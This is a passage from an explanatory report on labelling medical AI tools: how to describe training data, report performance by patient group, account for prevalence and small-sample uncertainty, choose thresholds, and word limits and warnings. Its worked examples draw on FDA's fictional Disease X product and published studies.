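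In FDA's draft guidance, the fictional maker of the Disease X product describes its training data in some detail. The data came from 30,000 patients in the clinical databases of two hospital networks. Each had an electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) within 30 days of each other. The echocardiogram was the reference standard, and patients counted as having Disease X if the wall of the left ventricle was at least 15 mm thick. One patient in five had the disease.

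The average age was 62, and 50.5% of the patients were women. Ten per cent were under 40, 10% were in their forties, 25% in their fifties, 30% in their sixties, 15% in their seventies and 10% were 80 or older. The maker gives race only in percentages, which make the small groups look larger than they are. The maker used half of the patients (15,000 people) for training, 20% for tuning and 30% for evaluating the tuning. The last two columns below are calculations that assume the same racial mix in each part of the data and the same disease rate in each racial group.

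| Race | Share | Patients out of 30,000 | Patients used for training | Of these, with Disease X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 22,650 | 11,325 | 2,265 |
| Black or African American | 13.6% | 4,080 | 2,040 | 408 |
| Asian | 6.3% | 1,890 | 945 | 189 |
| Two or more races | 3.0% | 900 | 450 | 90 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.3% | 390 | 195 | 39 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.3% | 90 | 45 | 9 |

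Judging by the bottom row, the training data included perhaps nine Pacific Islander patients with the disease, which is a good reason for a clinic in Hawaii to test the model locally. The reader cannot tell whether nine was too few. If the disease changes the heart trace in the same way in everyone, the model may have learned enough from the other 2,991 cases.

The table also has no entry for Hispanic patients, because the maker reports race but not ethnicity. Readers can't tell how many Black patients were under 50, or whether the disease was equally common in every group. This last point matters because a model may use a patient's group as a shortcut if one group had more disease in the training data, as FDA warns elsewhere in the draft. For the test data, the maker lists the exclusions and the number of patients on each electrocardiogram machine. It lists neither for the training data,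 and it gives no dates.

The maker calls its training patients "representative of the disease population" but gives no figures for that population. One reason to doubt the claim is that every patient had an echocardiogram, so a doctor had probably already suspected a heart problem. Yet the maker offers the product for screening where heart imaging may not be available, and many people screened there will have no suspected heart problem. They may have milder disease or none, and a lower prevalence would reduce the positive predictive value.

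The test may also not have been fully independent of the training data. The maker calls the two training networks Hospital A and Hospital B, and labels the five test sites A to E. If A and B are the same hospitals in both lists, 41% of the test patients came from places that also supplied training data. Elsewhere in the draft, FDA recommends that makers identify sites consistently and generally test at sites not used in development.

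On the completed model card, the maker leaves out the race and age tables for the training data and the 15 mm definition. It could fit the main facts into a short entry like this one, in which the dates, regions and machine counts are invented:

> We trained the model on data from 15,000 adults who were patients of two hospital networks in Ohio and Texas between January 2017 and June 2021. Of these, 3,000 had Disease X (left ventricular wall 15 mm or thicker on echocardiogram). All 15,000 had been referred for an echocardiogram, so the data do not represent people without suspected heart disease. Half were women, a quarter were 70 or older, and 45 people were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. We did not collect ethnicity. Machines A and B recorded 90% of the traces.

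### Missing, merged and private data

According to Fierce Healthcare, Aidoc notes on the card for its brain-bleed software that DICOM images, the standard format for medical scans, do not include race or ethnicity. The company checked how its data were distributed by age and gender, and says it takes other steps to limit racial bias.

Software can treat races differently even when its training data do not record race. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites research in which models identified patients' sex and age from chest X-rays alone, and Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms can infer race without being trained to. A maker in Aidoc's position can ask the hospitals that supplied the scans to match them to patient records and return only the totals by race and ethnicity. If the hospitals cannot do this, FDA recommends that the maker explain in the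 file why the information is missing and justify using the data without it. The label would need only the statement "Race and ethnicity were not recorded with the images," perhaps with a description of the areas the hospitals serve.

Hospitals that record race may use different categories, even within one study. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, tested a model that reads electrocardiograms on two groups of patients. The first group was 49.5% White, 10.3% Asian, 6.2% Black and 33.9% "other". The second was 29.4% White, 16.7% Black, 30.0% Hispanic, 12.9% other and 11.2% unknown. The first list has no category for Hispanic patients and the second has none for Asian patients, so a reader cannot fully compare the two groups.

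Merging categories makes such lists easier to combine but can hide differences. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) cites a study that found broad race categories can make performance gaps look smaller than they are. Alderman and colleagues ask for an explanation of any merging and, where possible, the original categories. A label has room for a one-line note on merging, such as "Other includes Hispanic patients at two of three sites", and can link to the full conversion table.

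Too much detail about very small groups can identify people. If a label for a single-hospital dataset reported one Pacific Islander woman over 80 with a rare disease, her neighbours might recognise her. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries, information about a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. They recommend publishing totals instead of individual records when identification is a risk. For a very small group, a label can state "fewer than 10", which protects the patients and still warns readers that the group is small. Moving the patients into "other" also protects them, but readers can no longer see how few there were.

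Some makers license data from companies that collect hospital records, and may not know much about the patients. Hsieh and colleagues licensed records from Dandelion Health, but they name the three health systems that supplied them, give the period (August 2019 to October 2023), and report patients' age, sex and illnesses. Makers can require these details in the contract before they buy data. If a maker has already bought a dataset with an incomplete description, Alderman and colleagues advise stating what is missing and why.

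A model may also have been trained on other data at an earlier stage. Hsieh and colleagues started with a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers train on a very large dataset and then adapt to a specific task. The first stage used 983,200 heart traces from three public collections, and the adaptation used the licensed records. The label for such a product should describe the data from both stages, even if the writer knows much less about the first. This gap in knowledge is widest for products built on language models (see "Keeping the label current, and labelling products built on language models").

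### Does the make-up of the training data predict performance?

Much of the argument for describing training patients depends on the idea that a model does worse in groups that were rare in its training data. Some studies support this. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares model performance by age in three public X-ray collections. Patients under 40 made up 6% to 32% of each collection, and performance was worst for them in all three. But the paper uses the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and so tends to fall where disease is rarer, as it often is in young people. A shortage of young patients in the training data may therefore be only part of the cause.

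*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* offers a better comparison, between two eye-scan models whose first-stage training data came from patients of different ages. In one dataset, 28% of patients were under 40 and 4% were over 70. In the other, 1.5% were under 40 and 52% were over 70. When the researchers adapted both models to detect diabetic eye disease, the model trained on the younger dataset had an AUROC 0.073 higher than the other model in patients under 40 and 0.047 lower in patients over 70. This is the pattern one would expect if the ages of the patients in the training data mattered, though the datasets may have differed in other ways.

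Evidence on race and sex is more mixed. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports an AUROC of 0.901 in White patients and 0.870 in Black patients, and suggests that uneven representation caused the difference. The database included more men than women, yet the AUROC was slightly higher in women.

Hsieh and colleagues present the most direct challenge. They trained versions of their model to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle, using the same number of heart traces each time, from men only, women only, White patients only, non-White patients only, or a mixture. In women, the AUROC was 0.882 for the version trained on men and 0.864 for the version trained on women. In Black patients, it was 0.925 for the version trained on White patients and 0.908 for the version trained on non-White patients.

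The make-up of the data still had some effect. In men, the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.858 when the training data contained only women. Every version was first trained on the same set of nearly a million traces from varied sources, so no version was built on one group alone. Four of the twelve authors work for the company Carelog. The authors caution against applying the result to other tasks and note that equal AUROCs do not rule out differences in calibration or false alarms.

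In other electrocardiogram studies, too, how well a model works across racial and ethnic groups varies with the task. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* describes a model for leaking heart valves that was trained on East Asian patients and worked well across ethnic groups in the United States. *Advances in Electrocardiogram-Based Artificial Intelligence Reveal Multisystem Biomarkers* cites one model that predicted heart failure less well in younger Black patients, and another, for weak pumping of the heart, whose accuracy did not depend on race.

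Performance measures can make a model look better for a patient group than it is. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, a model that predicted long-term opioid use after surgery scored much higher in Black patients than in White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample. The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, which suggests that differences between the patients, rather than the model, caused part of it.

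In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why results vary so much. They adapted models to several tasks, including reading chest X-rays and classifying skin lesions. For each characteristic, such as age or type of image, they built 11 training sets of the same size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. On the chest X-rays, the age mix of the training set made no difference, and the model did equally well on older patients even if it had not trained on any. In the skin task, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source dataset if it had not trained on any from that source.

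The researchers argue that a group's share of the training data matters when the model encodes that group's images differently from those of other patients with the same diagnosis. In two large radiology models, these encodings differed more by imaging characteristics than by age, ethnicity or gender. Balancing the training data by sex or race therefore had little effect, while balancing by procedure or by the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy by about three percentage points. The effects were up to ten times steeper when the researchers retrained the whole model instead of only its last layer. The racial categories were broad, so the finding for "white" and "non-white" patients may not hold for narrower groups.

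A label should give the equipment and sites at least as much space as the demographics. Its writer should not treat a group's small share of the training data as proof of poor performance in that group. For example, the writer can accurately put "Few patients over 80, performance in this group not established", but needs a test result to write "less accurate over 80".

The demographic table is still worth publishing as a warning. Makers often draw training and test patients from similar places, so a group that is rare in the training data is likely to be rare in the test data too, which makes the system's measured performance for that group uncertain. Results by group would be better evidence, but nobody has published them for most commercial products. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of radiology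 products gave results by sex, age or race. Alloula and colleagues also warn against using their findings as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

### The trade secret objection

Some makers treat details of their training data as trade secrets. Industry groups did so in 2021 comments to FDA, and Aidoc did so on its card. Collecting and labelling scans is expensive, and a list of named hospitals could show a competitor where to buy the same data. A licence may also forbid the maker from naming its supplier.

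Alderman and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with commercial interests, but they argue that a summary is valuable even when the maker does not share the data. Some of them work for Google or Roche Diagnostics, so this is not only the view of academics and regulators. Companies have also shown that they can describe their data. Carelog's staff helped write a paper that names its hospital systems and dates, and HTI-1 has required record vendors to describe exclusions and representativeness.

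Most of the sensitive details remain useful when stated less precisely. A purchasing committee learns nearly as much from "four community hospitals in the Midwest" as from the four names, and "about 30,000 patients" is as useful as the exact number. FDA can see the names in the confidential file.

The objection is stronger for details that help a reader less. The shares of each sex and race often predict little, so a maker can fairly say that publishing them helps only modestly, though it burdens the maker very little. The objection is weakest for exclusions. If a maker left out patients with pacemakers, a hospital that does not know this may use the tool on such patients, and competitors gain little from the information.

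A maker that withholds an item should say so on the label. A committee that reads "Number of training patients withheld as confidential" can then ask for the number under a confidentiality agreement.

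## Reporting performance, overall and by patient group

The performance figures on a label depend on both the software and the patients it was tested on. FDA's draft guidance gives enough numbers for its fictional Disease X product to show how much prevalence and the size of each patient group affect those figures.

### The Disease X figures, step by step

The model was tested on 25,000 patients, about 5,000 at each of five health systems. It flagged 4,200 of the 5,000 patients who had the disease and 3,400 of the 20,000 who did not.

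| | Disease X | No Disease X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,200 | 3,400 | 7,600 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Sensitivity is 4,200 of 5,000, or 84% (95% confidence interval 82.9% to 85%). Specificity is 16,600 of 20,000, or 83% (82.5% to 83.5%). The positive predictive value is 4,200 of 7,600, or 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%), and the negative predictive value is 16,600 of 17,400, or 95.4% (95.1% to 95.7%). The lower confidence limits for sensitivity and positive predictive value are above the maker's targets of 75% and 50%, respectively.

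A label should print the table itself so that readers can recalculate every figure from it, and the writer should check that the table adds up. In FDA's version, the grand total is 2,500 instead of 25,000, and a typing error garbles the interval for the positive predictive value. The model card a few pages later has the right figures.

The plain-language statement in FDA's example follows from the same figures. At a prevalence of 20%, 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.84 gives the 168 patients correctly flagged, and 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.17 gives the 136 wrongly flagged, or about 0.8 false alarms for each correct flag. The statement omits the number of patients with the disease whom the software misses, which is 32 of 200. A clinician using a screening tool needs that number, so it should go in the same sentence.

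The statement also has placeholders for the same figures under standard care. A maker should fill them in, since 136 false alarms could be more or fewer than a clinic has now. The label can leave out the draft's "number needed to predict", because few clinicians will know how to use it. It is 1 / (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1), which is 1.97 here.

One comparison in the example makes the new device look better than it did in testing. A table in the summary lists its sensitivity as 87%, compared with 82% for the older device it resembles. But the 87% comes from the tuning evaluation, a step in building the model. Its sensitivity on the test data was 84%, which cuts the lead from five points to two. The headline figures on a label should all come from the test data.

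Cases that the software rejects also affect its measured performance. FDA describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which discards more photographs as poor quality. That app will probably score better, because some of the photographs it discards are hard to diagnose rather than poor in quality. FDA suggests reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the software had got all of them wrong. If the Disease X software had rejected 5% of the traces from patients with the disease, its worst-case sensitivity would be about 80%.

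A label should also state whether the figures describe the software alone or clinicians using it. The Disease X figures describe the software alone. For tools that help clinicians read medical images, FDA usually expects a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software.

### Why the label needs the prevalence

The positive predictive value of 55% holds only where about one patient in five has the disease. A reader can work out the value for another prevalence with a standard formula, in which *p* is the prevalence:

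positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

At a prevalence of 5%, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042 and the denominator is 0.042 + (0.95 × 0.17) = 0.2035. The result is 0.042 ÷ 0.2035, or 21%. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
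|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 168 | 32 | 136 | 55% |
| 10% | 84 | 16 | 153 | 35% |
| 5% | 42 | 8 | 162 | 21% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 168 | 5% |

If 5% of patients had the disease, a clinic would send about four healthy patients for an echocardiogram for each patient with the disease. In clinics without heart imaging, which the product is meant for, the true prevalence may be closer to 5% than to 20%. Prevalence also affects whether the product meets its target of a 50% positive predictive value. If the maker had tested the same software in clinics where 15% of patients had the disease, the positive predictive value would have been 47%, below the target.

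Real products show the same effect. *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* describes a model that detects acromegaly, a disorder of excess growth hormone, from pictures of hands. Its AUROC was 0.90 at both test hospitals, and its sensitivity was 89% at the first and 90% at the second. Its positive predictive value was 44% at the first and 93% at the second. Those figures imply that about 11% of the people tested at the first hospital had the disorder, compared with about 75% at the second.

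Some test sets contain far more disease than any clinic would see, because researchers add cases to get enough of them. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* warns that its positive predictive value comes from such a set and would be lower at a routine prevalence of 5% to 10%. It is better to publish both the value from the test set and the value expected at routine prevalence. For a prenatal genetic test validated on 11,235 pregnancies, *The Implementation and Clinical Validation of a Whole-Genome Sequencing Non-Invasive Prenatal Test* reports the observed predictive value and the one expected in the general population, calculated in an ordinary spreadsheet.

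The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity do not change with the setting, which is often untrue. Patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The 21% is therefore an estimate for a hospital to check against its own results.

### How little a small group can show

The overall sensitivity in the Disease X test has a narrow interval because 5,000 patients had the disease. The interval for each racial group depends on how many of its patients had the disease. The next table assumes that 20% of every group had the disease and that the model detected as close to 84% of them as whole numbers allow. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest textbook formula when numbers are small.

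| Group | Share of test | Patients | With Disease X | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 18,875 | 3,775 | 3,171 | 83% to 85% |
| Black or African American | 13.6% | 3,400 | 680 | 571 | 81% to 87% |
| Asian | 6.3% | 1,575 | 315 | 265 | 80% to 88% |
| Two or more races | 3.0% | 750 | 150 | 126 | 77% to 89% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.3% | 325 | 65 | 55 | 74% to 91% |
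| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.3% | 75 | 15 | 13 | 62% to 96% |

Among Pacific Islander patients, the software might miss anywhere from one case in 25 to more than one in three. The maker's target required the lower limit for sensitivity to reach 75%, and neither of the last two groups meets it, although the software detected about 85% of the cases in each. For an 80% chance of meeting the target in one group, the maker would need to test about 825 patients from that group, including about 165 with the disease. Without deliberate recruitment, a test would need 275,000 people to include that many from a group that makes up 0.3% of patients.

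The example gives a sensitivity of 83.6% for Pacific Islander patients, which is impossible with 15 patients who have the disease, since 12 of 15 is 80.0% and 13 of 15 is 86.7%. On a real label, a percentage to one decimal place would make a group of 15 look as well studied as a group of 3,775. A count such as "13 of 15" would show how small the group is and take less space.

Tests for rare diseases have the same problem even when the groups are much larger. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 24,427 women who had screening mammograms, of whom 2,647 had had breast surgery. At the study's rate of 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, that group would contain only about 21 cancers. In *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline*, only one of the 28 men had the condition.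 The model gave him a lower score than every other man, so the AUROC for men was 0.000.

### Oversampling, pooling or stating that performance is unknown

The maker can recruit more patients from the small group, which statisticians call oversampling. Finding 425 more Pacific Islander patients for the Disease X test would bring the group to 500, with about 100 cases and an interval of roughly 76% to 90%. The maker would then have to weight the overall results so that the extra patients did not distort them. Recruiting patients already known to have the disease is cheaper and still lets the maker measure sensitivity. But it makes the group's positive predictive value meaningless until someone recalculates it, and these patients may have more advanced disease than those the software will screen.

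Merging small groups narrows the interval but can hide poor performance in one of them. If the maker merged the last two groups in the table, the result would be 68 of 80, or 85%, with an interval of 76% to 91%. The result would be the same if the model had detected 60 of 65 American Indian patients and only 8 of 15 Pacific Islanders. Pooling patients from the same group across several studies or years of use avoids this problem.

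If the maker can do neither, it should state that the performance is unknown. The FDA expects enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only when the maker makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients, enough for meaningful results. A maker can therefore legally sell a product tested on few patients from some groups, but the label should not present the results for those groups as conclusive.

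Makers of products that read text can also test small groups by rewriting the same cases for each group. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three language models on 286 published cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex, so every group had 286 cases. This test shows whether a model reacts to the words "Black woman", but not whether it works on the illnesses and records of real Black women.

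A performance entry for the Disease X product could read as follows. The last sentence uses the count from the table above.

> We tested the software once, on 25,000 patients at five US health systems. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 had Disease X. The software flagged 168 of them and missed 32. It also flagged 136 of the 800 patients without the disease. In a clinic where 50 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the software would correctly flag about 42, miss about 8 and raise about 162 false alarms. We have not established how well it works in Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients because the test included only 15 who had the disease, of whom it detected 13.

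### Studies that found gaps behind a good overall score

*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry et al., 2025) evaluates Lunit INSIGHT DBT, which looks for breast cancer in three-dimensional mammograms and was cleared by FDA in 2023. The researchers ran the software on 163,449 past screening exams from 59,358 women at four Emory Healthcare hospitals in Georgia. Of these exams, 1,368 had led to a cancer diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.91, close to the 0.93 in the clearance file, and sensitivity was 73% at the threshold supplied with the product.

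Sensitivity was 83% for invasive cancers and 55% for non-invasive ones (the software missed 206 of 454), which are still confined to the ducts or lobules of the breast. The software also did worse when the image showed calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often the only sign of an early cancer. On these exams, its sensitivity was 66% and its AUROC was 0.80. In a later version of the study in *Nature Communications*, which covers 167,860 exams, Brown-Mulry and colleagues report the same figures for non-invasive cancers and calcifications.

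Because of this gap, overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of cancers. A third of the cancers at Emory were non-invasive. If only a tenth had been, the same software would have had an overall sensitivity of 80%.

Brown-Mulry and colleagues call the software's performance robust across race, age and ethnicity, but at the product's threshold it detected 71% of cancers in Black patients and 77% in White patients, with false alarms in 7% of cancer-free exams in both groups. A label that gave only the AUROC by race would not have shown this difference, because the AUROC was almost the same for Black patients (0.91) and White patients (0.92). A simple comparison of the two detection rates gives a p-value below 0.05, but it does not account for the study's other comparisons or any difference in the types of cancer, so it does not prove bias.

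The study has two limitations. Lunit paid for part of it and employs some of the researchers, and the reported sensitivity counts only cancers that radiologists found at screening. Another 105 women were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of a normal reading, and the software flagged 33 of their exams. Including these women would lower the sensitivity from 73% to 70%.

Gaps by sex, age and race do appear in other systems. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a research model that learned to read chest X-rays from the accompanying written reports. On 666 X-rays, it matched or beat three radiologists overall, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. Its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' did, and the largest gaps were between groups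 defined by both race and sex, such as White men and Black women. On a much larger collection from Boston, the model wrongly reported X-rays as clear about 20 percentage points more often in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80.

Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings on 39,053 X-rays from Spain. For 31 of the findings, the miss rate differed by more than five percentage points between men and women. Some of the most striking results rest on few patients. The gap between young and old patients was 100 percentage points for a breathing tube in the neck, but only 163 X-rays showed one. The p-values in the comparison with radiologists, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are also far too small for a test on 666 images, probably because they come from comparing random resamples of the same images. The pattern across five datasets is better evidence than any of these single figures.

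A hospital should check for performance gaps between patient groups in risk scores as well as in image readers. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* includes an audit of a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive care patients. On 9,806 test patients, the AUROC was 0.897 overall, 0.955 at ages 18 to 49 and 0.853 at 80 and over. The model ranked patients least accurately in the oldest group, which also had the highest death rate, 17.1%.

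### Which groups to report

FDA's list of subgroups for the submission file adds the user's skill level and the device's settings, where relevant, to the subgroups on its list for the label. Disease characteristics belong on both lists, as the Emory results show, since the largest gap in them was between types of cancer. Medical history can matter too. In the mammography study of 24,427 women, 21% had had breast surgery or had a small metal clip from a biopsy, either of which can change how the breast looks on an image.

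The Disease X example follows neither list fully. Its tables leave out disease severity and sex, although half the patients were women. They also lack specificity and prevalence for each group, which makes some results impossible to interpret. For example, hospitals B and D had almost the same sensitivity, but the positive predictive value was 51.4% at B and 57.9% at D. If hospital B's specificity matched the overall figure, about 17% of its patients must have had the disease. If it had the usual prevalence of 20%, its specificity must have been about 80%. The first explanation would be harmless, but the second could mean a problem with the hospital's equipment.

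The maker should choose the groups before seeing the results. If the comparisons are independent, then with 21 groups, as in the Disease X example, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will differ from the rest at the usual 5% significance level by luck alone. A maker that chooses the groups afterwards can also leave out those that did badly. FDA asks for the subgroup plan in the study protocol, and the label can link to it.

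Combined groups, such as Black women under 40, can have worse results than any of the groups they combine. They also get smaller with each characteristic added. The Disease X test would include about 172 Black women under 40, 34 of them with the disease, so detecting 29 of those 34 would give an interval of 70% to 94%. Six racial groups, six age bands and two sexes make 72 combinations. At Emory, the 1,368 cancers fell into 215 combinations of race, ethnicity, breast density, cancer type and imaging finding, an average of six cancers in each. A maker should report the few combinations where it has reason to expect poor performance, such as an earlier study, and leave the rest to be studied in larger datasets.

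A patient group's AUROC can mislead even when the group is large, because it depends on how varied the patients are. A very sick patient is easy to rank above a very healthy one. This helps explain why the opioid model in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* had a higher AUROC in Black patients, whose predicted risks varied more than those of White patients. A hospital can learn more about what will happen to its patients from each group's sensitivity, specificity and calibration at the threshold in use.

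### Thresholds, and why the groups cannot be equal on everything

A single threshold can give different results in different groups even when the model ranks patients about equally well in each. At Emory, the software detected 71% of cancers in women under 50 and raised false alarms in 5% of those without cancer. In women aged 75 or over, it detected 81% and raised false alarms in 12%. The AUROC was similar, at 0.93 in the younger women and 0.91 in the older ones, but the older women's scores were higher whether or not they had cancer, so more of them exceeded the threshold.

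*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, describes a similar result for race and sex. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold so that a chest X-ray model gave false alarms in 20% of all healthy patients, then scored each group by its sensitivity minus its false alarm rate. For detecting fluid around the lungs, Black patients scored about 11% below the average across groups. For identifying X-rays with no abnormality, women scored about 7% below the average.

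A maker could respond by setting a separate threshold for each group. This can equalise sensitivity, but lowering the threshold for one group causes more false alarms in that group. Separate thresholds also work only if the hospital reliably records the characteristic that defines the groups. Clinicians already accept age-adjusted cut-offs for some blood tests, such as D-dimer, which helps to rule out blood clots. Thresholds by race or sex are more contentious, and they arguably make race or sex an input to the tool, in which case the federal nondiscrimination rule would apply.

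No choice of thresholds will make a tool perform equally well in two groups on every measure if the disease is more common in one of them. Suppose the Disease X software has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83% in two groups, one with a prevalence of 20% and the other with 5%. By the formula above, a flag is right 55% of the time in the first group and 21% in the second, so the predictive values differ even though the error rates are the same. To bring the second group up to 55% without missing more patients, the software would need a specificity of 96% in that group, which the model may not be good enough to reach.

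Calibration conflicts with equal error rates for the same reason. Software might display only two risks, about 55% for flagged patients and about 5% for the rest, matching the true rates at a prevalence of 20%. For both displayed risks to be accurate in the group with a prevalence of 5%, the software could flag only about 8 patients in 1,000. It would detect about 4 of the 50 with the disease, a sensitivity of 9% instead of 84%. The conflict is less extreme for a tool with finer scores. Error rates and calibration can both be exactly equal only if the groups have the same prevalence or the tool never makes a mistake.

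In the Emory data, cancer was nearly three times as common in exams of women aged 75 or over (1.28%) as in those of women under 50 (0.48%). The positive predictive value was nearly equal, at 8% in the older women and 7% in the younger, but the error rates differed. If the software had matched its overall sensitivity of 73% and false alarm rate of 7% in both groups, the positive predictive value would have been about 12% in the older women and 5% in the younger.

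A single "fairness" figure on a label tells readers little, because a maker can usually find one measure on which two groups look alike. The label should state which measure the maker tried to equalise and why, and report the others beside it. For a screening test that leads to a harmless scan, a missed case usually matters most, so equal sensitivity is a sensible aim. For a tool that prompts a risky treatment, clinicians need a flag to mean the same thing for every patient, which favours equal predictive values or good calibration in each group. Even a small calibration error can matter when the treatment is risky. In one audit of an intensive care model, predicted and actual death rates differed by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients, and the researchers said the predictions for that group needed correction before the model was used.

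If a maker follows FDA's advice to report every group at every threshold, the full table for a product with three thresholds and 21 groups has 63 rows. The label can show the overall result at each threshold and the worst group result at the threshold in use, with a link to the full table.

### External tests, local tests and different answers

An external test uses patients from places that did not supply the development data, and the maker can run it before sale. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, in different kinds of practice, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. A local test uses patients from the hospital that is about to adopt the tool, so only that hospital can supply them. The local results may differ from the label for several reasons other than a faulty product.

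In the clearance data for the Lunit software, sensitivity was 86%, specificity 84% and positive predictive value 84%. At Emory the figures were 73%, 93% and 8%. Positive predictive value fell because cancer was much rarer at Emory, where 0.84% of exams showed it, while the clearance figures imply about half did in that test. With the clearance sensitivity and specificity, a hospital with Emory's cancer rate should have expected a positive predictive value of only 4%. Emory did better than that because its false alarm rate was less than half as high. The drop in sensitivity matters more, and a hospital should ask the maker about it.

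Sensitivity and specificity often move in opposite directions between hospitals, as if someone had changed the threshold. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* reviews models that detect high blood pressure in the lungs. One model's sensitivity rose from 81.0% on its developers' own data to 93.9% on external data, while its specificity fell from 79.6% to 58.7%, which doubled the rate of false alarms among healthy patients. Another model's sensitivity was 80% in both tests, while its specificity rose from 74% to 84%. Buyers could not have predicted either change from the model's label, but external figures on the label would have given them reason to check the threshold on their own patients.

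Routine patients can also be harder for an AI tool to assess than test patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, another review, describes a 2023 study of a commercial Samsung tool designed to find nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. In routine patients, the tool had a sensitivity of 54.5% and a positive predictive value of 5.5%, compared with 80.0% and 35.7% for the radiologists' ordinary reports.

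A hospital may not learn much about missed cases from the month-long trial run in the Disease X example, which it can replace with a test on past records. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the system detects 42, its estimated sensitivity is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 92%. The hospital would notice a very large drop in sensitivity, but not a drop from 84% to 78%. It would get a better estimate of specificity, because 950 patients do not have the disease.

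Measuring sensitivity also requires a diagnosis for patients whom the software did not flag. A hospital that orders echocardiograms only for flagged patients learns the software's positive predictive value but nothing about the cases the software missed. The hospital can fix this by testing a random sample of unflagged patients. A label can help by stating how many patients a local test needs, which reference standard to use, and which results should lead the hospital to call the maker.

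## Writing limits and warnings, and testing whether readers act on them

A clinician who knows that software detects 84% of cases still has to decide what to do about a patient it may have missed. To help with that decision, the entry on limits should identify the affected patients or situation, briefly explain the reason, and describe what to do instead.

### Wording the limits

Sendak and colleagues point out that papers on machine learning models rarely discuss directions for use or warnings. Their Model Facts label for Duke's Sepsis Watch specifically rules out use after a first episode of sepsis, so a doctor whose patient had sepsis last week knows to ignore the score. A vaguer warning, such as "caution in patients with complex conditions", would leave the doctor to guess whether last week's sepsis counted.

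Two other warnings on the same label could be clearer. One restricts the model to the settings in which Duke evaluated it, so the reader has to look those settings up. The other advises against using it in intensive care "without further evaluation", which is an instruction for the hospital committee, because clinicians can't evaluate a model during a shift. The warning for clinicians should be "Do not use in intensive care" until the committee has the results.

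The table gives examples for four kinds of limit. The wording is invented. The figures come from FDA's fictional Disease X product and the Emory study of mammography software.

| Limit | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Untested patients | "Performance may vary in some populations." | "We did not test the software on patients with pacemakers. Do not use it for them. If you suspect Disease X, refer them for an echocardiogram." |
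| Known failure | "May miss some cancers." | "The software missed 206 of 454 non-invasive cancers. Check every calcification yourself, even if the software marks nothing." |
| When not to use the output | "Use only as intended." | "Ignore the score once the patient has had an episode of sepsis." |
| Negative result | "Use clinical judgment." | "A negative result does not rule out Disease X. If you thought the patient had an even chance of having it, the chance is still about one in six. Refer for an echocardiogram." |

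The "one in six" follows from the sensitivity of 84% and the specificity of 83%. Of 100 patients with an even chance of having the disease, about 50 have it, and the software misses 8 of them. It correctly clears about 41 or 42 of the other 50. So about 8 of every 50 negative results are wrong, or 16%. The card's negative predictive value of 95.4% means that under 5% of negative results are wrong, but this holds only where one patient in five has the disease. Patients tested because of worrying symptoms usually have a higher risk than that.

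In FDA's example, the maker tells clinicians that a negative result should not rule out further non-invasive tests in a patient at high risk, but it doesn't define "high risk". The pacemaker limit is harder to find, because the maker lists it only among the exclusion criteria of the validation study, while the indications for use cover all patients over 22. A clinician would have to read the study design and work out that the exclusion applies to their own patient.

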